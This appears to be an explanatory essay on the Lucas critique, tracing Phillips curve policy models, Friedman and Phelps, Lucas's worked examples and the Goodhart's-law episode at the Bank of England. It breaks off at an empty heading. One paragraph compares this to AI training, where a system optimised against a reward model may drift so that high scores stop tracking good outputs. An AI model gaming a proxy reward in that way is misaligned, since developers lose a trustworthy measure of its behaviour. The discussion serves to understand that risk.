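# The Lucas critique and the search for models and objectives that survive their own use

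## What did governments use economic models for before 1976?

The Lucas critique is an argument in macroeconomics, the study of whole national economies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one government policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. He was criticising a practice that had become routine in the United States by the early 1970s. Economists estimated equations from past data, combined them into a model of the economy, and ran the model forward to show officials what a tax cut or a looser monetary policy would do. Officials also used the same models simply to forecast, and Lucas thought those forecasts were good and likely to improve.

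### Estimating a relation from past data

An econometric model is a set of equations that economists fit to past economic data. One equation might link households' spending to their income, and another might link housebuilding to the interest rate. Economists draw on theory to choose which quantities belong in each equation. They then estimate the equation's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one quantity moves with another, by choosing the values that bring the equation closest to the data.

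The equation at the centre of this history is a very small one. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, compared unemployment in the United Kingdom with the yearly change in money wages (wages in pounds, with no allowance for prices) from 1861 to 1957. He expected employers to bid wages up quickly when few workers were looking for jobs, and workers to resist cuts when many were, so that the relation would be strongly curved. For the years up to 1913 he grouped the observations into six bands by level of unemployment, averaged each band, and fitted a curve to the averages:

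$$w + 0.900 = 9.638\,u^{-1.394}$$

Here $w$ is the percentage change in wages over a year, $u$ is the percentage of the workforce without a job, and the three numbers are the parameters. The equation gives wage growth of about 2.8% a year at 2% unemployment and zero at 5.5%.

The curve closely matched wage changes in many years that weren't used to fit it. Between 1925 and 1929, when unemployment averaged 10.94%, wages fell by 0.60% a year, and the curve gives a fall of 0.56%. In 1955, 1956 and 1957 wages rose by 6.9%, 7.9% and 5.4%, and the curve, using unemployment from seven months earlier, gives 6.8%, 8.0% and 5.2%. Some of the largest errors had an obvious cause. When import prices jumped, wages rose faster than the curve predicted. In 1951, for example, they rose by 10.5%, while the curve gives 5.2%. Despite the close fit in other years, Phillips called his conclusions tentative.

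The Phillips curve, as economists soon named it, is a reduced-form relation, meaning a statistical relation between observed variables that leaves out the mechanism producing it. Phillips offered an explanation involving employers and workers, but his equation includes neither them nor their expectations about prices.

### Forecasting and policy evaluation

An economist can use this curve for forecasting or for policy evaluation. A forecaster asks how fast wages will rise if things go on as they are and unemployment happens to be 2% next year. A policy adviser asks how fast wages will rise if the government pushes unemployment down to 2% and keeps it there. The two questions are easy to confuse because both answers come from setting $u = 2$. But the forecast only requires the old pattern to continue, while the policy evaluation requires it to hold even when the government tries to use it.

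Lucas wrote down the general version, which he called the theory of economic policy:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

The state of the economy next period, $y_{t+1}$, depends on its current state, on outside influences $x_t$ that include the government's choices, on the parameters $\theta$, and on random shocks $\varepsilon_t$. To forecast, an economist fills in the most likely future values of $x$. To evaluate policies, the economist fills in several alternative paths for taxes or the money supply and compares the results. In both cases, the economist holds $\theta$ fixed. This is a mild assumption within one policy regime, a period in which policy follows one stable rule, but a much stronger one when comparing regimes.

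Phillips's own data contain a small test of the stronger assumption. In the late 1920s the British government was restraining demand to lower prices and restore the pound's pre-war value in gold, and the curve still fit the data. However, the cost of living barely changed in those years, which later proved important.

### The menu

Samuelson and Solow (1960), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the curve to the United States in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*. They plotted American wage changes against unemployment and found the first look discouraging. The 1930s did not fit at all, and the other years suggested that the curve had moved. Early in the century, unemployment of 4 or 5% had been enough to hold manufacturing wages steady, but since 1946 it had seemed to take about 8%. Wages can rise as fast as productivity without pushing prices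 up, so they allowed for productivity growth of 2.5% a year to turn the relation between unemployment and wages into one between unemployment and inflation. They guessed that stable prices would require about 5.5% unemployment, and that reducing unemployment to 3% would mean inflation of about 4.5% a year. They described the resulting diagram in its caption as a "menu of choice".

On the next page they warned that the menu covered only the next few years and that policy might shift it. A spell of high unemployment could improve the trade-off by lowering people's expectations about wages, or worsen it by leaving behind workers whom nobody would hire. They had no evidence either way and declined to judge.

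Scholars disagree about whether anyone ignored the warning. The economist Kevin Hoover writes that many economists followed Samuelson and Solow in treating the curve as a set of policy trade-offs. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, reviewed what economists wrote about the paper in the 1960s and found that they did not take it as a case for inflationary policy. Forder looks right about the paper itself, given its plain caveats. But the idea of a policy menu did not depend on one article, because the large forecasting models came to include their own trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

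These models were Keynesian, meaning that they followed John Maynard Keynes in treating total spending as the main influence on output and employment, at least while wages and prices are slow to adjust. Backhouse and Cherrier (2019), in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*, trace the history of one that the Federal Reserve Board, the American central bank's governing body, developed with economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania between 1966 and 1970. The Board wanted one set of equations that could both produce forecasts for its policy meetings and show the channels through which a change in its discount rate or in bank reserves reached the rest of the economy. It wanted the second partly because members of Congress and outside economists were accusing it of making decisions on faith. The academics also wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman about whether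 the quantity of money or the level of spending was the better guide to output.

Lucas noted that when an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, forecasters lowered its constant term by the average error. According to Backhouse and Cherrier, clients of the commercial modelling firms paid for this kind of adjustment. It improves the next forecast without explaining why the equation went wrong, so it is little help in predicting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

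To find the combinations of inflation and unemployment a government could choose from, an economist simulated a hypothetical policy in such a model for some years and recorded average inflation and average unemployment. Repeating this with looser and tighter policies gave a series of points, and modellers called the line through them a long-run Phillips curve. The line sloped, which meant that the model implied a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas observed that models of this family had implied such a trade-off since 1955, when modellers first added equations for wages and prices, although its terms kept changing as the models were re-estimated.

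### The objection of Friedman and Phelps

Two economists argued in the late 1960s that there was no long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave in December 1967, Friedman (1968) started from the distinction between real and money wages, which Phillips had left out. Workers and employers care about real wages, meaning what the money will buy, but they bargain over money wages, so they have to guess future prices. Friedman thought Phillips had in effect assumed that everyone expects stable prices and goes on expecting them whatever happens.

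Friedman then described what happens when a central bank aims for 3% unemployment in an economy whose "natural" rate is higher. By the natural rate he meant the level consistent with balance in real wages, given features of the labour market such as minimum wages, unions and the cost of finding out about vacancies. He thought it could change. The bank expands the money supply and spending rises, so firms sell more and hire more workers. Because prices rise before wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, but workers still judge their pay by the old prices and believe it has gone up. Unemployment falls. Then workers notice the higher prices and ask for more pay, real wages recover, and unemployment returns towards its old level with inflation now higher. To keep unemployment at 3%, the bank has to keep raising inflation above what people expect. Friedman estimated that the first phase lasts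 two to five years and full adjustment takes a couple of decades, but he called these estimates a personal judgement.

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had already put the idea into a model. In simplified notation:

$$\pi = f(u) + \pi^e$$

Inflation is $\pi = f(u) + \pi^e$, where $f(u)$ is a Phillips-type term that rises as unemployment $u$ falls, and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. Expectations gradually catch up with experience. In Samuelson and Solow's menu, $f(5.5) = 0$ and $f(3) = 4.5$, so a government that holds unemployment at 3% gets 4.5% inflation at first. Once people expect 4.5%, inflation rises to 9%, and once they expect 9%, it rises to 13.5%. Inflation can settle only at the one unemployment rate where $f(u) = 0$, but at that rate any level of inflation can persist.

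In Phelps's model, a government can push unemployment down temporarily, but inflation will be permanently higher as a result. This can be worthwhile, depending on how much the country cares about the present relative to the future.

If expected inflation feeds into actual inflation less than one for one, a long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment survives, though it is steeper than the short-run curve suggests, as Phelps acknowledged. Some estimates from the period found that past inflation had only a weak influence on wages. Phelps replied that past inflation is a poor measure of expected inflation, and that expected inflation had varied only over a small range in the years economists had studied. If so, economists could not learn much from the data about how people would behave once inflation was high.

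### The 1970s

The United States appeared to move along the curve during the 1960s, as unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation rose from 1.1% to 5.5%. The following years look quite different. This table shows annual averages, with unemployment rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012) and consumer price inflation from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index 1913*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Consumer and Gross Domestic Price Indexes* (2003) gives the same inflation figures for 1979 and 1980.

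| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |

Unemployment was almost the same in 1974 as in 1962, but inflation was nine times as high. On Samuelson and Solow's menu, that level of unemployment went with roughly stable prices.

Friedman and Phelps had published before any of this happened, which counts in their favour but does not establish that changed expectations were the main cause, let alone the only one. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and more expensive oil can raise both prices and unemployment without anyone changing how they form expectations. Phillips had made an exception for this kind of import shock. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that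 Keynesian modellers doubted whether changed behaviour explained what happened in the 1970s. Oil is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because in 1971, two years before the first oil shock, inflation was already more than three times its 1962 level, with slightly higher unemployment. Both causes could have contributed to the inflation peaks of 1974 and 1980, and annual averages cannot separate their effects.

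Rancan (2022) argues in *The "Place of the Phillips Curve" in Macroeconometric Models* that the debate over Friedman's and Phelps's hypothesis did not affect the model-building agenda of the Federal Reserve Board's research division in the 1970s and 1980s.

People who train AI systems face a similar question. They choose an objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. They can rarely measure what they actually want, so the objective is usually a measurable proxy for it. One common proxy is a reward model, which developers fit to human judgements of a system's outputs and then use to score new outputs during training. Developers fit the reward model to outputs the system produced before it was trained to raise those scores, and they need to know whether high scores will still go with good outputs afterwards.

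## What did Lucas argue?

Lucas wrote his paper because the economist Karl Brunner, who was organising a conference on the Phillips curve at the University of Rochester, asked him to survey the evidence. Lucas finished a handwritten draft in early April 1973, presented the paper on 20 April and revised it in May, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues. The conference volume came out in 1976, so economists cite that year. Lucas wrote the paper before the first oil shock and before American inflation passed 10%, although many economists have read it as an explanation of stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the mid-1970s.

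Lucas thought most of the usual complaints about large models, that they were too big, too simple or too messy, were ill-informed. His own objection would hold even if an economist had estimated every equation perfectly. The estimates would still describe the economy only under the old policy, and more data from that regime would not change this.

Lucas claimed little originality. He found the idea implicit in the work of Friedman and two other economists, John Muth and Frank Knight. The early econometricians Ragnar Frisch, Trygve Haavelmo and Jacob Marschak had raised the same problem decades before.

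### Behaviour depends on the policy rule

Lucas attacked the framework $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$, in which the economist treats the parameters $\theta$ as fixed and the path of policy $x_t$ as arbitrary, meaning that no rule or probability distribution generates it.

Lucas argued that these two assumptions conflict. The parameters in $\theta$ summarise people's decisions, such as how much of a pay rise households spend or how many machines firms buy. Nearly all such decisions depend on what people expect in the future. A firm choosing a machine that will last ten years needs some view of taxes over that time, and if taxes could follow any path at all, the firm's problem would have no solution. So the $\theta$ that an economist estimates reflects what people believed about policy during the years in the data. An economist who holds $\theta$ fixed while changing the policy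 is assuming that those beliefs will stay the same.

The economist Thomas Sargent, who later wrote with Lucas, explained this using football (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*). Someone who has watched hundreds of matches can predict quite well where the attackers will stand. If the league changes the offside rule, the attackers will stand somewhere else, and predictions based on the old matches will be poor.

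In place of the old framework, Lucas proposed two equations:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

The government's rule $G$ sets policy according to the state of the economy, with parameters $\lambda$ (for instance, how far taxes fall in a recession) and random departures $\eta_t$. The equation for the economy is the same as before, except that $\theta$ is now a function of $\lambda$.

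In this scheme, a policy is a choice of $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ alters both the path of taxes or money and how people respond to any given path. The old method captures only the change in the path. To capture both, an economist has to know the function $\theta(\lambda)$, but data from a single regime provide just one point on it.

### Why most forecasts survive

As long as the government keeps the same rule, $\lambda$ stays constant and so does $\theta(\lambda)$, so a forecaster can keep using the old estimates.

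Lucas also noticed that forecasters didn't really treat $\theta$ as fixed. If it were fixed, older data would always sharpen the estimates, and the extreme years of the 1930s would be especially useful. Yet forecasters rarely used figures from before 1947. They also re-estimated their wage and price equations often, besides adjusting the constants by recent errors. He thought a method devised by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott came closer to what they were doing. In it, the parameters take a random step each period:

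$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \zeta_t$$

A forecaster who believes this will give recent data the most weight and correct for recent mistakes.

If $\theta$ is fixed, a model that makes small errors one quarter ahead will also give reliable long-run simulations, but if $\theta$ drifts, it may not. Suppose a parameter typically moves by 0.1 each quarter, in a random direction. Today's estimate will be off by about 0.1 next quarter, which hardly matters, but by about 1 after 25 years, and the likely error grows without limit. So a model could forecast the next quarter very well and still be useless for comparing long-run policies.

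The random walk describes the drift without explaining it. Lucas attributed some of the drift to new technology and some to people adapting as policy changed, and he thought ignoring this adaptation would produce large errors in policy simulations.

### Consumption and rational expectations

Lucas gave three examples, starting with household spending because he thought economists understood it best. He used Friedman's theory of consumption, in which households spend a steady share $k$ of their permanent income. Permanent income, $y^p$, is the constant yearly income that would be worth as much to a household as the income it actually expects:

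$$c_t = k\,y^p_t + u_t, \qquad y^p_t = (1-d)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} d^{\,i}\,E_t(y_{t+i})$$

Here $c_t$ is spending, $u_t$ is a random disturbance, $d$ is the value today of a dollar next year, and $E_t(y_{t+i})$ is the income the household expects to receive in $i$ years. Economists cannot observe those expectations directly, so they need an assumption about how people form them.

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, had proposed that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Under this assumption, called rational expectations, people's forecasts match the true probabilities implied by the model of their economy. Muth meant it as a description and not as advice to firms. He did not suppose that business owners solve equations, that their forecasts come true or that they all agree. He argued that if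 economic theory predicted prices much better than firms did, somebody could make money by speculating or selling forecasts until the advantage disappeared. It follows that the way people forecast depends on how the economy works and should change when the economy does.

Many economists at the time assumed that people forecast by averaging past values, with the most recent counting most. In a panel discussion that Hoover and Young (2013) published as *Rational Expectations*, Lucas recalled that Muth turned this assumption into a question: what would income have to look like for that to be the best possible forecast? Muth found that it is the best forecast when income is subject to both lasting changes, such as a promotion, and passing ones, such as a bonus, and the household sees only the total. The best forecast for every future year is then

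$$(1-m)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} m^{\,j}\,y_{t-j}$$

The number $m$, between 0 and 1, depends on how large the passing changes are compared with the lasting ones. If most changes last, $m$ is small and the household goes mainly by its latest income. If most are temporary, $m$ is large and the household relies on a long average. Putting this forecast into Friedman's theory gives an equation that an economist can estimate from data on income and spending:

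$$c_t = k(1-d)\,y_t + k\,d\,(1-m)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} m^{\,j}\,y_{t-j} + u_t$$

In a world like Muth's, this equation would fit very well, and an economist might even find it by trial and error. But $m$ reflects what households have learned about their incomes, not their tastes.

Suppose that $k = 0.9$, $d = 0.95$ and $m = 0.6$, and that the government announces it will permanently pay every household an extra \$100 a year. Permanent income rises by \$100 immediately, so spending rises by \$90. The estimated equation treats the \$100 like any other change in income, which might or might not last. It predicts extra spending of about \$39 in the first year, \$59 in the second and \$72 in the third.

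Suppose the government instead announces a single payment of \$100. Permanent income rises by only \$5 and spending by \$4.50, but the equation again predicts \$39. So it greatly underestimates the response to the first policy and greatly overestimates the response to this one. This is also why Lucas did not entirely exempt short-term forecasts from his critique. A tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary can make even the next forecast wrong.

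The error shrinks over the years with the permanent \$100, but Lucas showed that it can persist under other policies. If the payment grows by 3% a year, his formulas imply that the old equation's prediction settles at about 41% of the true effect. He also considered a policy that randomly adds to income in some years and subtracts from it in others, averaging zero. Average spending doesn't change, but the latest year's income becomes a less reliable guide to future income, so households should give it less weight, and $m$ rises. The old equation will then be permanently wrong about how much spending fluctuates.

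The economist Franklin Fisher had remarked that a government may be able to fool all the people some of the time. Lucas agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't support the old equation. If households don't understand a new policy, nobody can say how they will revise their forecasts, and there is no reason why their mistakes should reproduce their old behaviour.

The evidence for rational expectations is mixed. Muth cited surveys in which an industry's average forecast was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although firms tended to underestimate the size of changes. The economist Michael Lovell told the panel that Muth tested the idea in the 1980s on the forecasts of five firms and it failed, though Muth called the results tentative because the sample was so small. The economist Robert Shiller told the same panel that he had found no trustworthy index of American house prices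 until he helped to create one, so before then house buyers could hardly have based their expectations on such data.

These failures weaken Lucas's remedy much more than his criticism. The old consumption equation breaks down if households merely treat a permanent raise differently from a bonus, which seems very likely. But to calculate the new behaviour in advance, an economist needs to know exactly how people forecast, and Lucas used rational expectations to specify that. Goutsmedt and colleagues similarly say that rational expectations is one possible solution to the problem, and that one can accept the problem without accepting this solution.

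### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new machinery from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated in 1967 how much such measures raise investment, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. They treated each tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy machines now instead of later.

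Lucas assumed a capital cost of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. At those rates, a firm that buys a machine for \$100 without any tax credit spends \$114 including the cost of capital. It sells the machine for \$85 after a year, so the year's use costs \$29.

A 10% credit reduces the purchase price to \$90. If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers also get 10% off new machines, so the used machine sells for only \$76.50. The year's use costs \$26.10, a saving of \$2.90. If the credit is for this year only, the firm buys at \$90 and sells at the full \$85, so the year's use costs \$17.60.

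A credit that comes and goes also affects investment in the years without it. A firm that is sure of a credit next year does better to wait. If it bought a machine today, it would pay full price and then have to sell it in competition with discounted new machines, so a year's use would cost \$37.50. When the credit arrives, investment rises because the cost is low that year and because firms make the purchases they had put off.

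In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital, $\delta$ is depreciation, $q$ is the chance of a credit next year if there is none now, and $p$ is the chance that an existing credit continues. The table applies this to the \$100 machine. The ratios in the last column are the same for a credit of any size.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Cost, credit on | Fall in cost | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
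|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever offered, then permanent ($q=0$, $p=1$) | \$29.00 | \$26.10 | \$2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one ($q=0.2$, $p=0$) | \$30.70 | \$17.60 | \$13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years ($q=1$, $p=0$) | \$37.50 | \$17.60 | \$19.90 | 6.9 |

Lucas called the middle case the more realistic one. He cautioned that firms in his model can reach their desired stock of machines within a year, and that the ratio of 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller if they adjusted more slowly. The ratio also compares years with and without the credit in an economy that is used to it, so it doesn't measure the effect of introducing such a system. Even so, he concluded that a temporary credit might stimulate investment several times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's estimates suggested.

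In this example, the old method was wrong because it underestimated the policy's effect. The example therefore counts against reading the Lucas critique to mean that government policy is powerless, as people sometimes do.

Lucas did not offer a corrected estimate for the actual credit of 1962, because he would have needed to know what rule companies thought the government was following. The credit was new, so companies had little evidence of what that rule was.

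### Deriving a Phillips curve

Economists who tested Friedman and Phelps's argument against the data, including Lucas, kept finding a long-run trade-off. Lucas told the 2011 panel that a Phillips curve he had worked out with Leonard Rapping implied one, and that he couldn't reconcile this with Friedman's argument, which seemed right to him. His third example in the 1976 paper resolves the conflict with an economy in which a trade-off appears in the data but the government cannot use it.

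The economy has many separate markets for the same good. A seller produces more than usual when the price in their own market looks high compared with prices elsewhere:

$$y_i = y_n + \beta(P_i - P_i^e)$$

Here $y_i$ is output in market $i$, $y_n$ is normal output, $P_i$ is the local price and $P_i^e$ is the seller's estimate of the general price level. All four variables are in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly output responds.

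Sellers see their own price right away but not the general level $P$. The local price is the sum of the general level and a local part, $P_i = P + z_i$. The local part $z_i$ averages zero and has variance $\tau^2$. From past experience, sellers expect the general level to be $\bar P$, with variance $\sigma^2$ around it. When a seller's price is unexpectedly high, the cause could be strong local demand, which is a reason to produce more, or general inflation, which is not. If both parts follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the general level is

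$$P_i^e = (1-s)P_i + s\bar P, \qquad s = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The number $s$ is the share of price surprises that sellers should put down to local conditions. Substituting the estimate into the supply equation gives $y_i = y_n + s\beta(P_i - \bar P)$. In the average over all markets the local parts cancel out, which leaves

$$y = y_n + s\beta(P - \bar P)$$

Everyone knows last year's price level, so a surprise in prices is the same as a surprise in inflation. With $\pi$ for inflation and $\pi^e$ for expected inflation, the equation becomes

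$$y = y_n + s\beta(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$, $\tau^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so that $s = 0.8$, and that inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%. A seller whose price rises by 7% has had a surprise of 5 points. They put 4 points down to local demand and 1 to general inflation, and raise output by 4%. An economist who collects data from this economy will find that

$$y = y_n - 1.6 + 0.8\,\pi$$

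The relation between inflation and output is real and stable, and it will forecast well as long as policy stays the same. It also seems to let policymakers raise output by accepting more inflation, since each extra point of inflation goes with 0.8% more output.

The government accepts this trade-off and announces that inflation will average 6% from now on. The estimated equation predicts that output will rise by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2%. But sellers now expect 6%, so surprise inflation averages zero and output does not rise. Sellers still use the same rule for separating local from general price changes. Only the inflation they expect has changed, which moves the constant in the economist's equation from −1.6 to −4.8.

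If the government also makes inflation less predictable, the slope changes too. When $\sigma^2$ rises from 1 to 12, $s$ falls from 0.8 to 4/16 = 0.25. Sellers have learned that most price surprises are general inflation, so they mostly ignore them. A surprise of 4 points, which used to raise output by 3.2%, now raises it by 1%.

Here the policy parameters $\lambda$ are average inflation and its variance $\sigma^2$, and the behavioural parameters $\theta(\lambda)$ are the constant $-s\beta\pi^e$ and the slope $s\beta$. An economist who knew $\beta$ and $\tau^2$ could calculate $\theta(\lambda)$ for any policy. Lucas expected $\beta$ to be fairly stable, because it depends on things like how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He saw no reason for $\tau^2$ to change with the government's management of demand. He did not test either assumption.

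A variant explains why the tests had gone against Friedman and Phelps. Suppose inflation is persistent, so that half of any rise this year carries over into the next. Sellers take this into account, so the economist's equation has a coefficient of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. Economists using the standard test added the two coefficients and took the sum, 0.4, as the lasting gain in output from one more point of inflation, but the true lasting gain in this economy is still zero. King and Watson (1994) made the general point that if inflation never changed permanently during the years in the data, economists cannot work out the effect of a permanent change without a full model of behaviour.

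The model predicts that output will respond less to demand where demand is more erratic, which can be tested by comparing countries. Lucas did this in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), using data from eighteen countries for 1951–67. In the United States, an extra 1% of total spending in money terms raised output by 0.91%. In Argentina, where the variance of spending growth was about 24 times as high, it raised output by 0.01%, and in Paraguay by 0.02%. Lucas admitted that his sample really contained only two kinds of country, with two volatile and sixteen stable. Among the stable countries, the pattern is much less clear. Sweden, for example, had steadier spending than the United States, but its output responded less than a third as strongly. The results for Argentina and Paraguay fit the theory, but two countries are weak evidence for it.

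Lucas eventually gave up on this account of the Phillips curve. He had worked out a fuller version in an earlier paper, hoping to explain why prices are slow to adjust, but he told the 2011 panel that "Basically it didn't work". His argument against the old method still holds, because he only needed an economy in which a reliable statistical relation is worthless as a guide to policy. But an economist who had used the model to calculate $\theta(\lambda)$ for a real government would have been relying on a mechanism that Lucas himself came to doubt.

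### Does the syllogism hold?

Lucas described his whole paper as working out a single syllogism. An econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules, and those rules change when the variables people have to forecast begin to behave differently. Therefore any change in policy changes the model.

Decision rules are only part of a large model. It also contains accounting identities and physical relations, such as the rate at which machines wear out, and a new tax rule does not change those. People do not always decide optimally, but Lucas's argument works almost as well if they follow rough habits, provided that the habits change when circumstances do.

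The claim that optimal rules change with the environment is hard to dispute, since the best decision depends on the best available forecast. It is less clear how quickly real people adapt. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the economist Edmond Malinvaud thought people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. Franco Modigliani, one of the leading Keynesian modellers, accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy. But in an interview that Goutsmedt and colleagues quote, he doubted that most people know what the money supply is, and could imagine them reacting much more to a tax cut than to news about money growth. If Malinvaud and Modigliani were right, the problem Lucas identified should be serious for a policy like the investment tax credit, which directly changes a firm's tax bill, and milder for a technical change at the central bank.

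The conclusion follows only with another premise, that a change in policy alters the behaviour of the variables people have to forecast, and this isn't always true. A central bank that cuts interest rates in a recession, as it always has, changes $x$ but not $\lambda$. The old estimates already reflect how people respond to such cuts. "Any change in policy" therefore has to mean a change in the rule, and one that matters to the people whose behaviour the economist is modelling.

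Even then, the syllogism doesn't show how much the parameters will move. The tax credit shows that the error can be large, but only in a worked example. Lucas and Sargent accepted in 1979 that whether a particular model's parameters stay fixed is an empirical question, and the tests economists later ran were mostly about the size of the shift.

### Taking citizens into confidence

Lucas considered whether policymakers could avoid the problem by ignoring the long run and choosing whatever policy looks best over the next few quarters, in the hope that $\theta$ changes slowly. He thought most practical advisers already worked this way, but he rejected the approach. Some policies, such as the temporary tax surcharge, change behaviour at once, and slow changes still do harm when they arrive. He noted that Phillips curves had roughly predicted the early phase of the inflation then under way, but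 not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

Lucas proposed that economists evaluate only policy rules, and only rules that people know. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the new pattern gradually, and at first it may look random. Nobody can predict how their behaviour will change in the meantime. If the government openly debates a new rule, explains it and sticks to it, the public and the economist have the same understanding of what policy will do, so the economist at least has a chance of predicting how people will respond. Lucas thought economists could make good estimates of the effects of tax rules that respond automatically to recessions, if the law set out those rules in a stable and widely understood form.

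Lucas's argument for rules is unusual because he didn't claim that they produce better results. He saw no theoretical reason why an official with full discretion couldn't outperform every rule. But he argued that nobody could establish this from data, because economists cannot predict how the economy will respond to unannounced decisions.

The proposal is hard to apply to a new rule, which has no track record. An economist must get $\theta(\lambda)$ from other regimes or from theory, and the theory may be wrong. People also take time after the announcement to decide whether to believe it. Shiller said at the 2011 panel that models with rational expectations have to assume away changes of regime, since people often can't tell whether one has happened. Dale Mortensen, another economist on the panel, agreed that this was the central problem and said he didn't know how to handle it as a theorist.

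Secrecy would not avoid these difficulties. In the Phillips curve example, a government that secretly raises inflation from 2% to 6% gets its extra 3.2% of output only until sellers notice, and no estimate from the old data can show when that will be. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence", and he added that this seemed to fit well with a preference for democratic decision making.

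## Is Goodhart's law the same claim?

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, joked about how statistical relations between money and the rest of the economy kept failing soon after central banks began to rely on them. Economists now often cite the joke alongside the Lucas critique, and the British episode behind it fits Lucas's argument well. But people also use the name Goodhart's law for other problems, including one in which a relation disappears from the data while the mechanism behind it keeps working.

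### The British demand for money

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. His memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recalls that he was in effect the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well. The Bank soon needed that knowledge. Britain had devalued the pound in 1967 and turned to the International Monetary Fund for support, and the Fund set ceilings on credit that it calculated from an assumed demand for money. The demand for money is the amount that households and firms want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. If it is predictable, officials can work out how much money is consistent with their target for income growth.

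The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether it was predictable in Britain. The estimates he published in 1970, with Andrew Crockett's help, suggested a fairly stable relation for both narrow money (M1, mainly cash and current accounts) and broad money (£M3, which adds interest-bearing deposits).

The Bank used this result as one argument for abolishing the lending limits that had applied to the main banks almost continuously since 1939. If people hold predictably less money when interest rates rise, the Bank can restrain money growth through interest rates alone. Officials also thought the limits made banking inefficient, and that borrowers increasingly avoided them by going to other lenders. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way, and the Bank introduced the new system, called Competition and Credit Control, in 1971.

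In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than the equation predicted from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart thinks the reform explains a large part of this. It freed banks to compete for deposits, and they did so by offering much better interest rates. Some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which added to broad money without anyone spending more. The equation for M1 continued to work.

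Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead, and Goodhart agrees that policy was far too weak. He also notes that broad money surged before inflation did, which convinced British monetarists that it was the measure to watch. So a less exact link between money and later inflation may have held even after Goodhart's equation failed, although the oil shock makes that hard to judge.

### The remark in Sydney

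Goodhart presented *Problems of monetary management* (1975) at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, and included a joke about "Goodhart's Law". In *Goodhart’s law*, an encyclopaedia entry he wrote later, he words the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts "pressure" on it "for control purposes". In the memoir, the regularity "will collapse" whenever a government "seeks to rely on" it, and *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes this version.

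The difference matters because a government can rely on a relation without putting pressure on it. When the Bank dropped the lending limits in 1971, it was relying on the demand for money to stay stable but was not yet trying to hit a target for broad money. *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, describes authorities who seemed to care little about monetary control of any kind until 1974. The rules that banks worked under did change in 1971. In Lucas's notation, Goodhart had estimated $\theta(\lambda)$ under lending limits, and the Bank applied it to a regime without them.

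Goodhart also had evidence from other countries. Between 1972 and 1974 demand-for-money equations failed in most developed economies, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. This evidence is limited, as he later acknowledged. West Germany announced the first published monetary target only in late 1974. By his account, countries also tended to choose the measure with the most stable record. Some of that stability was probably luck, so the chosen measure was likely to deteriorate more than the others even if nobody tried to control it.

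Later work gives the pattern some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a study by Andersen of several developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that was targeted had a different relation to the economy from the measures that weren't. But central banks don't choose their targets at random, so targeting may not be the cause of the difference.

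### Who said it first?

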